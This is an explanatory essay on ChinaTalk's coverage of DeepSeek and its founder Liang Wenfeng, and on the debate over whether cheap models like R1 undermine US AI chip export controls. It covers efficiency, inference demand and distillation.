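# Jordan Schneider and ChinaTalk on DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng and chip export controls

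## ChinaTalk, DeepSeek and the events of January 2025

Jordan Schneider founded and edits ChinaTalk, an American newsletter and podcast about China, technology and US policy. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company founded by Liang Wenfeng, grew out of a hedge fund. In November 2024 ChinaTalk published an annotated English translation of a long interview with Liang. In January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 model made the company famous, and many commentators took the model's low cost as proof that US export controls had failed. The controls, first issued in October 2022, restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. Schneider and several of his guests disagreed, arguing that cheap models did not make the controls pointless and in some respects strengthened the case for them.

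The dispute turns on compute: the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to build and run AI models.

### Schneider and his newsletter

Schneider studied history at Yale and then worked at Bridgewater, a large hedge fund. By 2017 he was sick of the job and applying for every fellowship that might send him to Asia, as he recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, a podcast episode from the summer of 2026. The Yenching Academy of Peking University offered him a free master's degree. He spent three years in China, started ChinaTalk there, and has lived in the United States since the pandemic. ChinaTalk is now also what he calls a "little think tank", with about five researchers. Its newsletter grew by 60% in 2025 to 65,000 subscribers, according to ChinaTalk's *Our Year in Review* (2025), so it probably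 had about 40,000 when the DeepSeek story broke.

Schneider writes about chip policy from inside the Washington policy world. *Jordan Schneider*, his biography at the Center for a New American Security, lists him as an adjunct fellow in the think tank's Technology and National Security Program, whose staff often write about how the United States can keep its lead in AI. ChinaTalk also names Anthropic, a US competitor of DeepSeek, among its past funders, though Schneider says he accepts only unrestricted money. These ties are relevant when weighing his policy views. He asks how the United States can stay ahead of China in AI, and mostly takes for granted that it should.

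### DeepSeek and its models

Liang studied at Zhejiang University and in 2015 co-founded High-Flyer, a fund that trades using computer models. In 2021, before any US limits on AI chips, he began buying thousands of Nvidia graphics processors. Ma (2025), in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*, quotes a business partner who remembered Liang as a "very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" talking about a cluster of 10,000 chips, and said nobody took him seriously. High-Flyer did assemble 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. In May 2023 it spun off DeepSeek, which it funded without outside investment.

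DeepSeek first drew wide attention a year later, in May 2024, when it released a model named V2 and charged 1 yuan per million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. According to the interview in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*, that was about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth of that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Zhipu AI, a Chinese start-up, cut one of its prices within five days, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang maintained that DeepSeek earned a small margin even at that price, because V2's design needed less memory and computation for each answer. In *DeepSeek: The View from China*, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote that China's AI community rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a price war that involved the country's biggest technology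 firms.

AI models require compute at two stages, training and inference. Training produces the model by adjusting billions of internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until it predicts text well. Inference is the computation needed each time someone uses the finished model. A reasoning model shifts the balance toward inference because it is trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers, and every step uses tokens. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, explained that if a model used to reply in one second and now takes ten, the chips stay busy for ten seconds and can't serve anyone else in that time.

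OpenAI introduced the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. On 20 November DeepSeek (2024) put a rival, R1-Lite-Preview, on its website. The company claimed that it matched the preview version of o1 on two sets of mathematics problems, and reported that scores on one of them, the AIME competition, rose steadily as the model reasoned for longer. A week later, in the introduction to its translation, ChinaTalk wrote that DeepSeek's "latest R1 model" had beaten o1 on several benchmarks. This must have been the preview, since the full R1 was not released until two months later.

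V3 came next, on 26 December. It is an ordinary general-purpose language model, which answers straight away. DeepSeek (2024) gave its size as 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for any given token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek open-sources new AI model with 671B parameters* (2024) explains that the model contains many smaller networks with different specialities, and that a router sends each request to the one best equipped for it. The rest stay inactive, which saves computation. DeepSeek also reported an unusually low training cost of about $5.5 million.

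DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 is V3 with a further round of training. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (Ball 2025) describes the probable recipe behind o1, and R1's is similar. Developers give a base model hard problems in mathematics, science and coding, reward it for correct answers, and let it write at any length while it works. With enough of this training, the model starts to check its own work and correct its mistakes, although nobody has programmed it to do either. R1 matched or nearly matched o1 on graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and competitive programming.

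Ball puts R1's price at one twenty-seventh of o1's, but R1 was more expensive than V3. DeepSeek (2025) charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, against a list price of $1.10 for V3. R1 therefore cost about twice as much per output token, and it used many more tokens to answer a question.

DeepSeek released both models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download the parameters and run the models. R1's licence also lets people modify the model and sell what they build with it. DeepSeek called the release "fully open-source", which is a slight overstatement because, as Ball points out, the company did not release the training data.

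Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six small models, some of which run on a good laptop. Ball also thought it very likely that DeepSeek had trained V3 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, because V3 often named OpenAI as its maker. This suggests distillation but doesn't prove it, because by 2024 the web held plenty of text from ChatGPT, and a model can pick up that answer from ordinary web pages.

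### The chip rules up to January 2025

Which chips DeepSeek could legally buy depended on the month. Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek: What the Headlines Miss*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk, give most of the sequence:

- **October 2022.** The United States issues its first controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China.
- **After October 2022.** Nvidia designs the H800 to fit under the new limits and sells it in China. For DeepSeek's purposes it performs much like the H100, the chip that American laboratories were using. DeepSeek later trains V3 on about 2,000 of them.
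- **October 2023.** A revision of the rules bans the H800.
- **From then to January 2025.** Nvidia's H20 stays legal. It is weaker for training but still strong for inference, above all where a task needs a lot of memory.
- **December 2024.** New rules restrict exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip and matters most for inference.

The last two entries show an inconsistency in US policy. Washington had cut off the memory that Chinese firms needed for their own inference chips, but still let Nvidia sell them a finished chip that was good at inference. Heim and Huang wanted the government to address this inconsistency.

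In its final weeks, the Biden administration added the "diffusion framework", a set of rules on the use of advanced chips around the world, and revisions to the controls have continued since. A 132-page rule of November 2026 targets Chinese firms' use of chips through cloud services, which ChinaTalk estimates supply two-fifths of China's AI compute.

### The week of 27 January

Hardly anyone outside the field reacted for several days after R1's release. Then the DeepSeek app climbed Apple's US chart of free apps, passing ChatGPT to reach first place by 26 January. The app's description named V3 as its model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek AI assistant surpasses ChatGPT on US App Store* (2025), so many people who downloaded it because of the R1 news may have used the older model instead.

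On Monday 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The Nasdaq index lost 3% and the S&P 500 lost 1.8%, by Ma's figures in *Fortune*, and Constellation Energy, which had risen because investors expected data centres to need its electricity, dropped 20%. Investors had begun to doubt that AI companies needed to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars they had planned for hardware. Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American companies, and people in the industry used the phrase "Sputnik moment", which Just Security's *Diving Deeper into DeepSeek* also records.

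The judgment that export controls had failed rested on much the same reasoning as the share sales. If a Chinese firm could match OpenAI with few chips, then denying China chips had not worked. This argument was in print before the market fell. In *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage* (Schneider, 2025), recorded on 24 January, Brundage complained about an op-ed that made it. By early February, The Japan Times' *China's ability to innovate* (2025) reported that people saw DeepSeek as proof that the chip policy had failed, a conclusion the newspaper thought premature. A harsher criticism was that the controls had backfired. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *President's Inbox Recap* said that they were "catalyzing changes in the Chinese system" that would make it more innovative. Evidence against one of these criticisms does not necessarily refute the other,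 since a policy can slow a rival down and still push it to use resources more efficiently.

Commentators also disagreed about whether DeepSeek had timed R1 for the inauguration. Heim and Huang were sure it had, to shake confidence in American leadership, and noted that benchmark results for the preview had been public since November. Kevin Xu, an investor and former GitHub employee, disagreed in ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek: what it means and what happens next*. He said a company that wanted Western attention would not release V3 the day after Christmas, or R1 on a day when the Western press was focused on Trump. Xu's argument is stronger, because DeepSeek had promised in November that an open version was "coming soon", and two months is an ordinary wait.

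### What ChinaTalk published, and when

ChinaTalk had been covering DeepSeek for two months by then. The dates below come mainly from ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek* index page.

- **27 November 2024.** The annotated translation of Liang's interview, which the Chinese outlet Waves had published in July.
- **9 December 2024.** A translation of an earlier interview with Liang, from 2023, introduced by ChinaTalk's Lily Ottinger.
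- **23 December 2024.** An episode with Heim and Chris Miller, author of the book *Chip War*.
- **12 January 2025.** "DeepSeek's Edge", by Schneider and Ottinger, on what set the company apart.
- **24–25 January 2025.** The episode with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI after six years in its policy research and AGI readiness teams. Schneider rushed out the transcript the next day.
- **26 January 2025.** The guest essay by Heim and Sihao Huang.
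- **28 January 2025.** A translation of notes from a closed meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors, held two days earlier.
- **About the end of January 2025.** The episode with Kevin Xu.
- **5 February 2025.** Schneider (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview with Anthropic's chief executive that covered how to update the controls after R1 and how to defend models against distillation.

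The Miller and Heim episode predates the January panic, though its transcript reads like a response to it. ChinaTalk's audio listing, *AI Geopolitics in o3's Age with Chris Miller + Lennart Heim* (2024), dates it three days before V3 and four weeks before R1. In the episode, Heim says that DeepSeek's success does not show the controls to be failing. Schneider says that reasoning models make the case for export controls "even stronger" because they rely heavily on inference. He took that position before R1's release, so it was not an attempt to defend the controls against R1's success.

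On its index page, ChinaTalk credits the 26 January essay to Schneider, but Heim and Huang wrote it, and it also appeared on Heim's blog. Schneider's only visible contribution to the text is a bracketed aside, marked with his initials, about China's continuing access to Western cloud services.

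## What Liang Wenfeng said, and how ChinaTalk read him

Liang rarely speaks to the press. Before R1, he gave two long interviews to Waves, an offshoot of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Lily Yu (于丽丽) wrote up both. The first came out in May 2023, the month High-Flyer announced DeepSeek's name, and the second in July 2024, after V2 set off the price war.

### What Liang told Waves

In ChinaTalk's translation of the 2024 interview, Yu asked why DeepSeek designed its own model architectures when most Chinese companies copied the architecture of Meta's Llama. Liang answered that copying makes sense for a company that wants to release an application quickly, "but our destination is AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He thought it might take two, five or ten years. DeepSeek had bet on natural language, on multimodality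 (models that handle images and sound as well as text), and on mathematics and code. He compared mathematics and code to the board game Go because a program can check whether an answer is right, which lets a model teach itself. R1, released six months later, learned to reason in much the same way.

Liang said V2's low price, set slightly above cost, was a by-product of this research. Much of the saving came from multi-head latent attention, a redesign of the part of a language model that relates each word to the others. According to Yu's figures, it uses 5–13% as much memory as the usual method. Liang said he hadn't been trying to take customers from anyone. ByteDance was the first to match his price with a flagship model, and he believed the big firms were selling at a loss.

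Liang's reasons for publishing the models were partly practical. He argued that a lead that depends on secrecy doesn't last, and that OpenAI's closed approach can't stop others from catching up. He saw a team that knows how to innovate as the lasting advantage, and said openness helps attract such people because engineers enjoy seeing others build on their work. He also called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and promised that DeepSeek would not become closed source.

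Liang said the V2 team had no "wizards" and nobody who had come back from overseas. Its members were mostly new graduates, late-stage PhD students and people a few years out of university. Multi-head latent attention began as one young researcher's idea, and DeepSeek then formed a team that spent months getting it to work. Anyone could use the company's training chips without approval, and management assigned more resources once an idea looked promising.

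Later evidence suggests that DeepSeek's team was not entirely home-grown. The Hoover Institution studied the 356 researchers behind DeepSeek's seven main papers up to April 2026 and found that over half had never held an affiliation outside China, but a large minority had, including some who trained in the United States. Liang was talking only about V2 and may have been right about it. But Kevin Xu probably overstated the point in January 2025, when he told Schneider that everyone on the team had studied at Chinese universities.

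Liang thought the real gap between Chinese and American AI was "the difference between originality and imitation", rather than the one or two years people often cite. He said Chinese firms had spent thirty years waiting for better hardware and software to arrive from elsewhere. When Yu asked whether he planned to raise funds, Liang said he didn't in the short term. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said, adding that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

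The 2023 interview doesn't fully support this. In Cosmia Nebula's English translation of Yu (2023), *The Madness of High-Flyer*, Liang says he had approached venture capitalists but found that they wanted commercial products too soon to fund research. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek from its own budget, so the lack of outside money did little harm. The US chip rules don't come up, although they had been in force for seven months, possibly because Liang already owned his 10,000 A100s and Nvidia could still sell the H800 in China.

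Much else is the same in both interviews, including Liang's preference for young staff and his dislike of targets. But in 2023 he cared surprisingly little about economy, given DeepSeek's later reputation for thrift. He told Yu that innovation is expensive, inefficient and sometimes wasteful. A company can copy a published model in a few training runs, whereas research takes many experiments and comparisons, and so more compute. He compared his chips to a piano, which a family buys because it can afford one and has people eager to play it.

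### The fourfold estimate

One number from the 2024 interview later turned up in the argument over export controls, with a different meaning. Liang estimated that China's best developers needed about four times as much compute as the world's best to get the same result. He arrived at this in two steps:

- **Model structure and training.** Chinese models were perhaps half as efficient here, so they needed twice the compute for an equal result.
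- **Data efficiency.** They perhaps also needed twice as much training data, and it takes twice the compute to process it.

Multiplying the two factors of 2 gives a factor of 4. If the best foreign laboratory could train a model on 1,000 chips in a month, the best Chinese one would need 4,000 of the same chips to do so in the same time. Liang hedged both estimates and said DeepSeek was working to close the gaps.

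This is an estimate of inefficiency, and it would have been the same if China had owned more chips than the United States. Heim and Huang, however, wrote in their January 2025 essay for ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's leadership had acknowledged a "4x compute disadvantage", and they presented it as part of a compute gap between the two countries that export controls had widened. They then quoted Liang's remark about the chip embargo, introducing it with "He added", though he made it much later in the interview, in reply to the question about fundraising.

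A company with too few chips needs more of them, while one with inefficient methods needs better methods, which export controls can't directly prevent it from finding. The two problems compound. A laboratory that has half as many chips as its rival, and needs four times the compute for the same result, can do only an eighth as much useful work. If it catches up entirely on methods, it can do half as much as its rival.

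By January 2025 DeepSeek had probably closed part of the gap, since it released V3 and R1 after the interview. The estimate also described China's best developers in general, so it doesn't show how far behind DeepSeek was when R1 came out. Heim and Huang's argument that a lack of chips was holding DeepSeek back doesn't depend on the estimate. Liang's complaint about the bans supports their argument directly. He reportedly repeated the complaint to Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, according to Xu, who considered this the most reliable leak from their meeting.

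### Schneider's readings, and Xu's warning

Schneider first commented on Liang in a bracketed note inside the translation, next to the story of the young researcher. He argued that progress in algorithms is fundamentally different from progress in chipmaking. A chip engineer needs a PhD and years in industry to be really useful, but in AI "a really sharp and hungry 20something" can push the frontier, and China has many of them. He returned to this in ChinaTalk's interview with Xu, noting that Huawei had built up its chip work by poaching experienced engineers from Taiwan and South Korea, while DeepSeek avoided hiring people with long experience.

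Xu's explanation was that a Chinese chipmaker is trying to reproduce what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC already does, so one or two people who have done it before are extremely valuable. In AI research, Xu said, the leading laboratories are only months apart and nobody knows the next step, so experience matters much less.

If they are right, China can catch up in algorithms much faster than in hardware, which would make chips the more durable American advantage. But Schneider doesn't mention in his note how unusual DeepSeek's equipment was. Yu cites a Chinese media estimate that no more than five companies in China had over 10,000 graphics processors when the 2023 interview came out. Few other Chinese researchers in their twenties could experiment on anything like that much hardware.

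Schneider also compared DeepSeek to OpenAI before ChatGPT. Both had a leader with a very distant goal and little idea of how to make money. Both were small, with about 150 people at OpenAI in 2020 and about as many engineers at DeepSeek, and both paid exceptional young people very well. OpenAI eventually needed a partner with far more computing power and turned to Microsoft. Schneider thought that one of China's big technology companies might offer Liang a similar partnership, and that rival laboratories would try to lure away his staff.

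His third reading is less convincing. He told Xu that Liang's emphasis had moved from giving models to the world, in the 2023 interview, to proving that Chinese engineers could do "hardcore innovation", in the 2024 one. He and three colleagues had already called this a "stark shift in tone" in ChinaTalk's newsletter of 28 January 2025. That newsletter misdates the second interview to November 2024.

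The second half of this is right. National pride is almost absent from the 2023 interview but runs throughout the later one, where Liang says China should become "a contributor instead of freeriding". He recalls parents in 1990s Guangdong who thought studying was useless because there was so much money to be made, and he hopes a few successful innovators will change such attitudes. But he didn't become less idealistic about open source. In 2023 he said only that DeepSeek could share most of its results and combine this with commercial work. His flat promise never to go closed dates from 2024.

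Xu largely accepted the comparison with OpenAI, but warned against treating DeepSeek as typical of Chinese AI. The hedge fund financed it, so it was under no pressure to sell anything and could publish as much as it liked. It had also run its own data centre for years, and its engineers had learned to get the most out of the hardware. Other Chinese laboratories had to answer to investors or parent companies. The warning applies to both sides of the January argument, because an exceptional company's success is weak evidence about how Chinese AI as a whole was coping with the chip rules.

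### What became of two forecasts

In that conversation, Schneider and Xu differed on whether Beijing would keep letting companies release their best models, and events have since tested both predictions. Schneider doubted it would. He said the models of early 2025 were harmless enough because nobody could yet use a DeepSeek model on a laptop to break into a city's hospital system. Once models became that powerful, he expected the government to restrict what companies could publish. Xu was less sure, because Chinese officials had been praising open source, both as an industrial goal and as something China could offer poorer countries.

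So far the restrictions haven't come. DeepSeek has released all its models since R1 under the permissive MIT licence, according to ChinaTalk's August 2026 essay *The DeepSeek Thesis*. They include V3.2, from December 2025, and V4, from April 2026. Schneider gave no date, so he may still prove right, but his base case looks weaker than it did.

Xu guessed that DeepSeek had a good chance of keeping its self-funded structure for "at least another year or two". It did so for about seventeen months, until it closed its first outside funding round, of more than $7 billion, in June 2026. Dina (2026) reports in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* that Liang put in a controlling share and that the largest outside backers were Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Schneider's comparison with OpenAI held up fairly well, since a technology giant did invest, though Liang gave up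 less control than the comparison might suggest.

DeepSeek raised nearly $16 billion in a much larger round in October, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Phoenix) that relays The Information's figures, reports that state-owned investors supplied about 27% of the money, compared with 2% in the first round. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and the insurer China Life. The rising price of Nvidia's advanced chips had made money a problem for DeepSeek after all, and was part of why the company doubled its target partway through the round.

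DeepSeek had still not commented on the details by 20 November. Yicai Global reported in *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* that company registration records had by then revealed many of the investors' names. The state's larger stake gives officials another possible way to influence what the company releases, which is one reason not to dismiss Schneider's forecast yet.

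### The leaked minutes

In May 2026, while negotiating the first funding round, Liang met investors for four hours. Purported minutes of the meeting spread across the Chinese internet in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed them, and Bloomberg had not verified them as of 25 July. That day, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that the company had suspended its second round. Its unnamed sources attributed the pause partly to Liang's frustration over reports of what he had told investors. The pause ended with the October deal.

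Liang's annoyance suggests that the minutes came from a real meeting, but not that every line is accurate. Independent reporting also supports some of the content. A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that Liang had repeatedly told investors in May that he remained committed to AGI. Bloomberg separately reported that he had pledged to keep developing open-source models. The more specific claims, including those about DeepSeek's compute, Huawei's chips and chips bought outside the rules, need more caution.

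*The DeepSeek Thesis* is ChinaTalk's reading of these minutes. It describes a Liang much like the one Yu interviewed, but with a more definite idea of how to reach AGI. He now thinks the central problem is learning. Today's models depend on people feeding them good data, and he wants models that keep acquiring knowledge by themselves, though he admits his team doesn't know how to build them. He regards "world models", systems that learn to simulate their surroundings, as irrelevant to higher intelligence. He also thinks robots can wait, because he expects self-improving AI to solve robotics later.

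Liang's way of running the company has changed little. Staff rarely work overtime, and management tries to limit assigned tasks to half of their time. Staff spend the rest on research they choose, as long as compute is available. That condition is a little stricter than the unlimited access he described in 2024. Liang argues that good ideas come from idle curiosity, which people under constant pressure don't have.

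The essay also explains how DeepSeek can earn money while giving away its models. Most of its revenue comes from businesses. They could run the models on their own machines for free, so ChinaTalk infers that paying customers must be using DeepSeek's servers. Liang apparently suggested that this business might bring in hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026. The margins may be large. DeepSeek's own analysis from February 2025 put R1's theoretical revenue at $562,027 a day and its profit at 545% of cost, which implies daily costs of about $87,000. This is hard to reconcile with a price slightly above cost, unless Liang was also counting research or actual revenue was much lower. Liang has little interest in ordinary consumers, and in 2025 the company considered closing its chatbot.

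ChinaTalk also noticed that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. That alone would mean little, since investors had come to ask about returns and the minutes may be incomplete, but the subject is also missing from both Waves interviews. When ChinaTalk introduced its translation in November 2024, it pointed out that DeepSeek's mission statement mentioned curiosity about AGI but not safety. Liang may have private concerns, but he has had several good opportunities to mention them.

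## Why cheaper models need not mean less demand for chips

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). The paper takes DeepSeek's success as a sign that computing power matters less than American companies and officials had assumed. It also argues that the controls may have sped up China's progress, because "scarcity fosters innovation". Engineers who can't get more chips have to make better use of the ones they have. Once China can make leading-edge chips itself, it will have good methods as well as plenty of hardware.

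Schneider and his guests had several answers to this, and they are easier to judge separately.

### What V3 cost

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. It assumed a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of $5.576 million.

The sum covers only the official training run. As Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* acknowledges, DeepSeek itself said that it excluded earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. Heim and Huang say the sum also omits staff and infrastructure. It is based on a rental price, so it doesn't show what it costs to buy 2,048 chips.

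The run was still cheap. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but needed eleven times as many hours (30.84 million) on the better H100 chip. DeepSeek's reported figure is also believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million hours, which is close to that figure. The formulas don't predict how good the model will be, though, and people were surprised that so cheap a run had produced such a good model.

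### Efficiency multiplies compute

Heim and Huang's main argument was that an efficiency gain has two effects. It lets a company with few chips reach a given capability (the access effect) and a company with many chips reach a higher one (the performance effect). The terms come from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). In the paper's model, a developer's spending on compute determines how well its AI performs. Better methods reduce the cost of any given performance and increase the performance that any given budget buys.

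In an invented example, one laboratory has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000. Someone then finds a method that gets four times as much work out of every chip. The table shows how this affects the larger laboratory's lead. It measures compute in "old chips", where one old chip is the work a chip could do before the discovery.

| | Larger laboratory | Smaller laboratory | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
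| Before the discovery | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| Only the smaller one has the method | 100,000 | 40,000 | 2.5 |
| Both have it | 400,000 | 40,000 | 10 |

DeepSeek had published its methods, so American companies could copy any they lacked and restore the old ratio. Many commentators in January 2025 nonetheless reacted as if the situation in the middle row would last.

The last row is also bad news for supporters of the controls. If a dangerous capability takes 40,000 old chips, the smaller laboratory can now build it, however far ahead its rival is. Heim accepted this on ChinaTalk in December 2024, when he said that any given capability becomes easier to reach over time. The argument therefore supports using controls to protect a lead, but not to keep a particular capability out of China for good.

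How long a lead lasts depends on how fast methods improve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, without buying more chips, the smaller laboratory gets its factor of four in about nine months and matches its rival's original level in about fifteen.

Followers may move faster than that. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates the fall at 16 to 60 times a year for developers who are catching up, which would shorten the fifteen months to between seven and ten. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper objects that the result depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Many people believe that the makers of both models used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods.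 If so, the elevenfold gap between Llama and V3 also makes DeepSeek look better than a comparison with a more efficient American model would.

The ratio returns to 10 only if good methods spread. DeepSeek's did, but American ones often don't. Heim called new ideas "compute multipliers" and noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had stopped publishing many details of their architectures, although people could still learn them at the right San Francisco party. METR, an outside evaluator, discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could accelerate other developers. Such secrecy favours the larger laboratory. If that laboratory finds a further twofold gain and keeps it private, the ratio in the example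 rises to 20.

Some methods also work better with more compute. Davidson's (2026) *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture of experts, the design V3 uses, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in a very large one. If DeepSeek's published methods work this way, its richer rivals might gain more from them than DeepSeek does.

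Extra compute must also keep improving the models. Pilz and colleagues warn that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a developer with more compute can gain almost nothing and everyone else catches up. Language models as a whole don't seem to be near a ceiling. Liang said in May 2026 that he saw none in either Chinese or American models, according to an unconfirmed transcript in The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology. But many routine uses, such as filtering harmful messages, probably have one.

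### Whether total demand rises

A country can keep its lead even if the world needs fewer chips, so the claim that efficiency increases demand for them needs a separate argument. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) argues by analogy that if Henry Ford had made his cars go ten times as far on the same petrol, large oil reserves would have become more valuable.

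If cars needed only a tenth as much petrol per mile, total petrol use would depend on how much more people drove. Driving five times as far would halve it, while driving twenty times as far would double it. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in 1865. Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 were in effect betting on the first outcome, that cheaper models would reduce total demand for chips.

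The evidence since then favours the second, because by late 2026 the price of Nvidia's advanced chips had risen enough to strain DeepSeek's budget. This isn't proof, because tight supply also raises prices, and the controls restrict supply in China. Some evidence from before R1 pointed the other way. Chris Miller said on ChinaTalk that renting a graphics processor was reportedly cheaper in China than in the United States, which is strange if China is supposed to be short of them. He thought that either the shortage was less severe than people believed or Chinese demand was weak.

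### Reasoning models and inference

Schneider stated his own view most clearly in the same December conversation, when he said that reasoning models make the case for export controls "even stronger". He concluded from Heim's example of the ten-second answer that countries would need far more compute than before to improve productivity or national defence.

Heim and Huang estimate that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute to serve their models. If a company uses 70% this way and every answer starts to take ten times as long, it needs 7.3 times as many chips, provided nothing else changes.

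This argument is about inference, and would hold even if DeepSeek had never made training cheaper. Efficiency gains weaken it. If a new method cuts the compute for each second of reasoning by three quarters, the same company needs only about twice its original number of chips. V3's low training cost is therefore no evidence for Schneider's claim, and R1 supports it only because R1 uses so many tokens to answer a question.

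In his January interview with Miles Brundage, Schneider contrasted small versions of R1, which run on a handful of Mac minis, with Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project. Brundage replied that R1 and o1 were early models of a new type, and that developers with more chips could train them further, run more experiments and generate many answers before choosing the best. Reasoning models have improved enormously since then, which supports his argument. But it applies mainly to hard problems, and a small model on a Mac mini may be enough for a student who wants help with algebra.

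### Nobody asks for fewer chips

Schneider told Brundage that if export controls were useless in holding back Chinese AI, "no one would want to buy the chips anyway". Brundage had already argued that if having fewer chips were better, as the opposing argument implies, the United States should take chips away from American companies. He said DeepSeek would certainly like the option of buying 100,000 or 200,000 of Nvidia's best chips. Liang's complaint about the ban on shipments fits this.

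The argument shows that chips still matter, because companies don't pay tens of thousands of dollars for useless hardware. But it doesn't refute Brookings' other claim, since a company can want more chips and still learn something valuable from having to do without them. Brundage conceded part of this, saying that DeepSeek's efficiency "was made more likely because of export controls", but he denied that the benefit to China outweighed the loss.

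Whether chip scarcity helps a laboratory depends on the size of the efficiency gain it prompts. Suppose export controls leave a laboratory with 10,000 chips when it would otherwise have bought 40,000. The laboratory is better off only if scarcity leads it to a more than fourfold gain that it would not otherwise have found. To narrow the gap with its American rivals as well, it has to keep the method secret, but DeepSeek publishes its methods.

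It is also hard to tell how much of DeepSeek's efficiency came from a shortage of chips. Methods were improving quickly long before the export controls. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, although cheaper hardware accounts for part of that. Heim and Huang argue that finding efficient methods may require many chips because it takes a lot of trial and error, and DeepSeek could experiment on its 10,000 A100s.

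If the transcript in The Low Down is accurate, Liang's view is closer to Brookings'. He told investors that American companies don't learn to control costs because they don't have to, and that this may give DeepSeek a lasting advantage. He was raising money from the investors at the time, but the explanation is plausible, and the controls probably did make DeepSeek pay more attention to cost. However, nothing in this evidence suggests that the savings were worth more to DeepSeek than the chips it couldn't buy.

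### Distillation

Distillation is the strongest objection to the argument from efficiency. In the example of the two laboratories, each can use only what it trains itself. But a laboratory that trains on a stronger model's outputs gets some of the benefit of its rival's chips without owning them. Only the laboratory that is behind can gain this way, so the ratio doesn't simply return to 10.

Developers don't need many outputs from one model to train another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to further train an Alibaba model. A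 former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this approach appeals to developers with limited compute because they can use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped China. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and the US government was pressing Beijing on the subject, so the official's claim needs better evidence.

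When Schneider raised distillation in January 2025, Brundage said he expected companies to adapt, for instance by distilling their best models themselves before outsiders could. US authorities were still accusing Chinese companies of large-scale distillation in September 2026. Brundage also argued that chips would matter even if everyone had an equally good model, because people would want to run many copies to work on cybersecurity, homework and cancer at the same time. He compared this to preferring an hour of Einstein's time to a minute.

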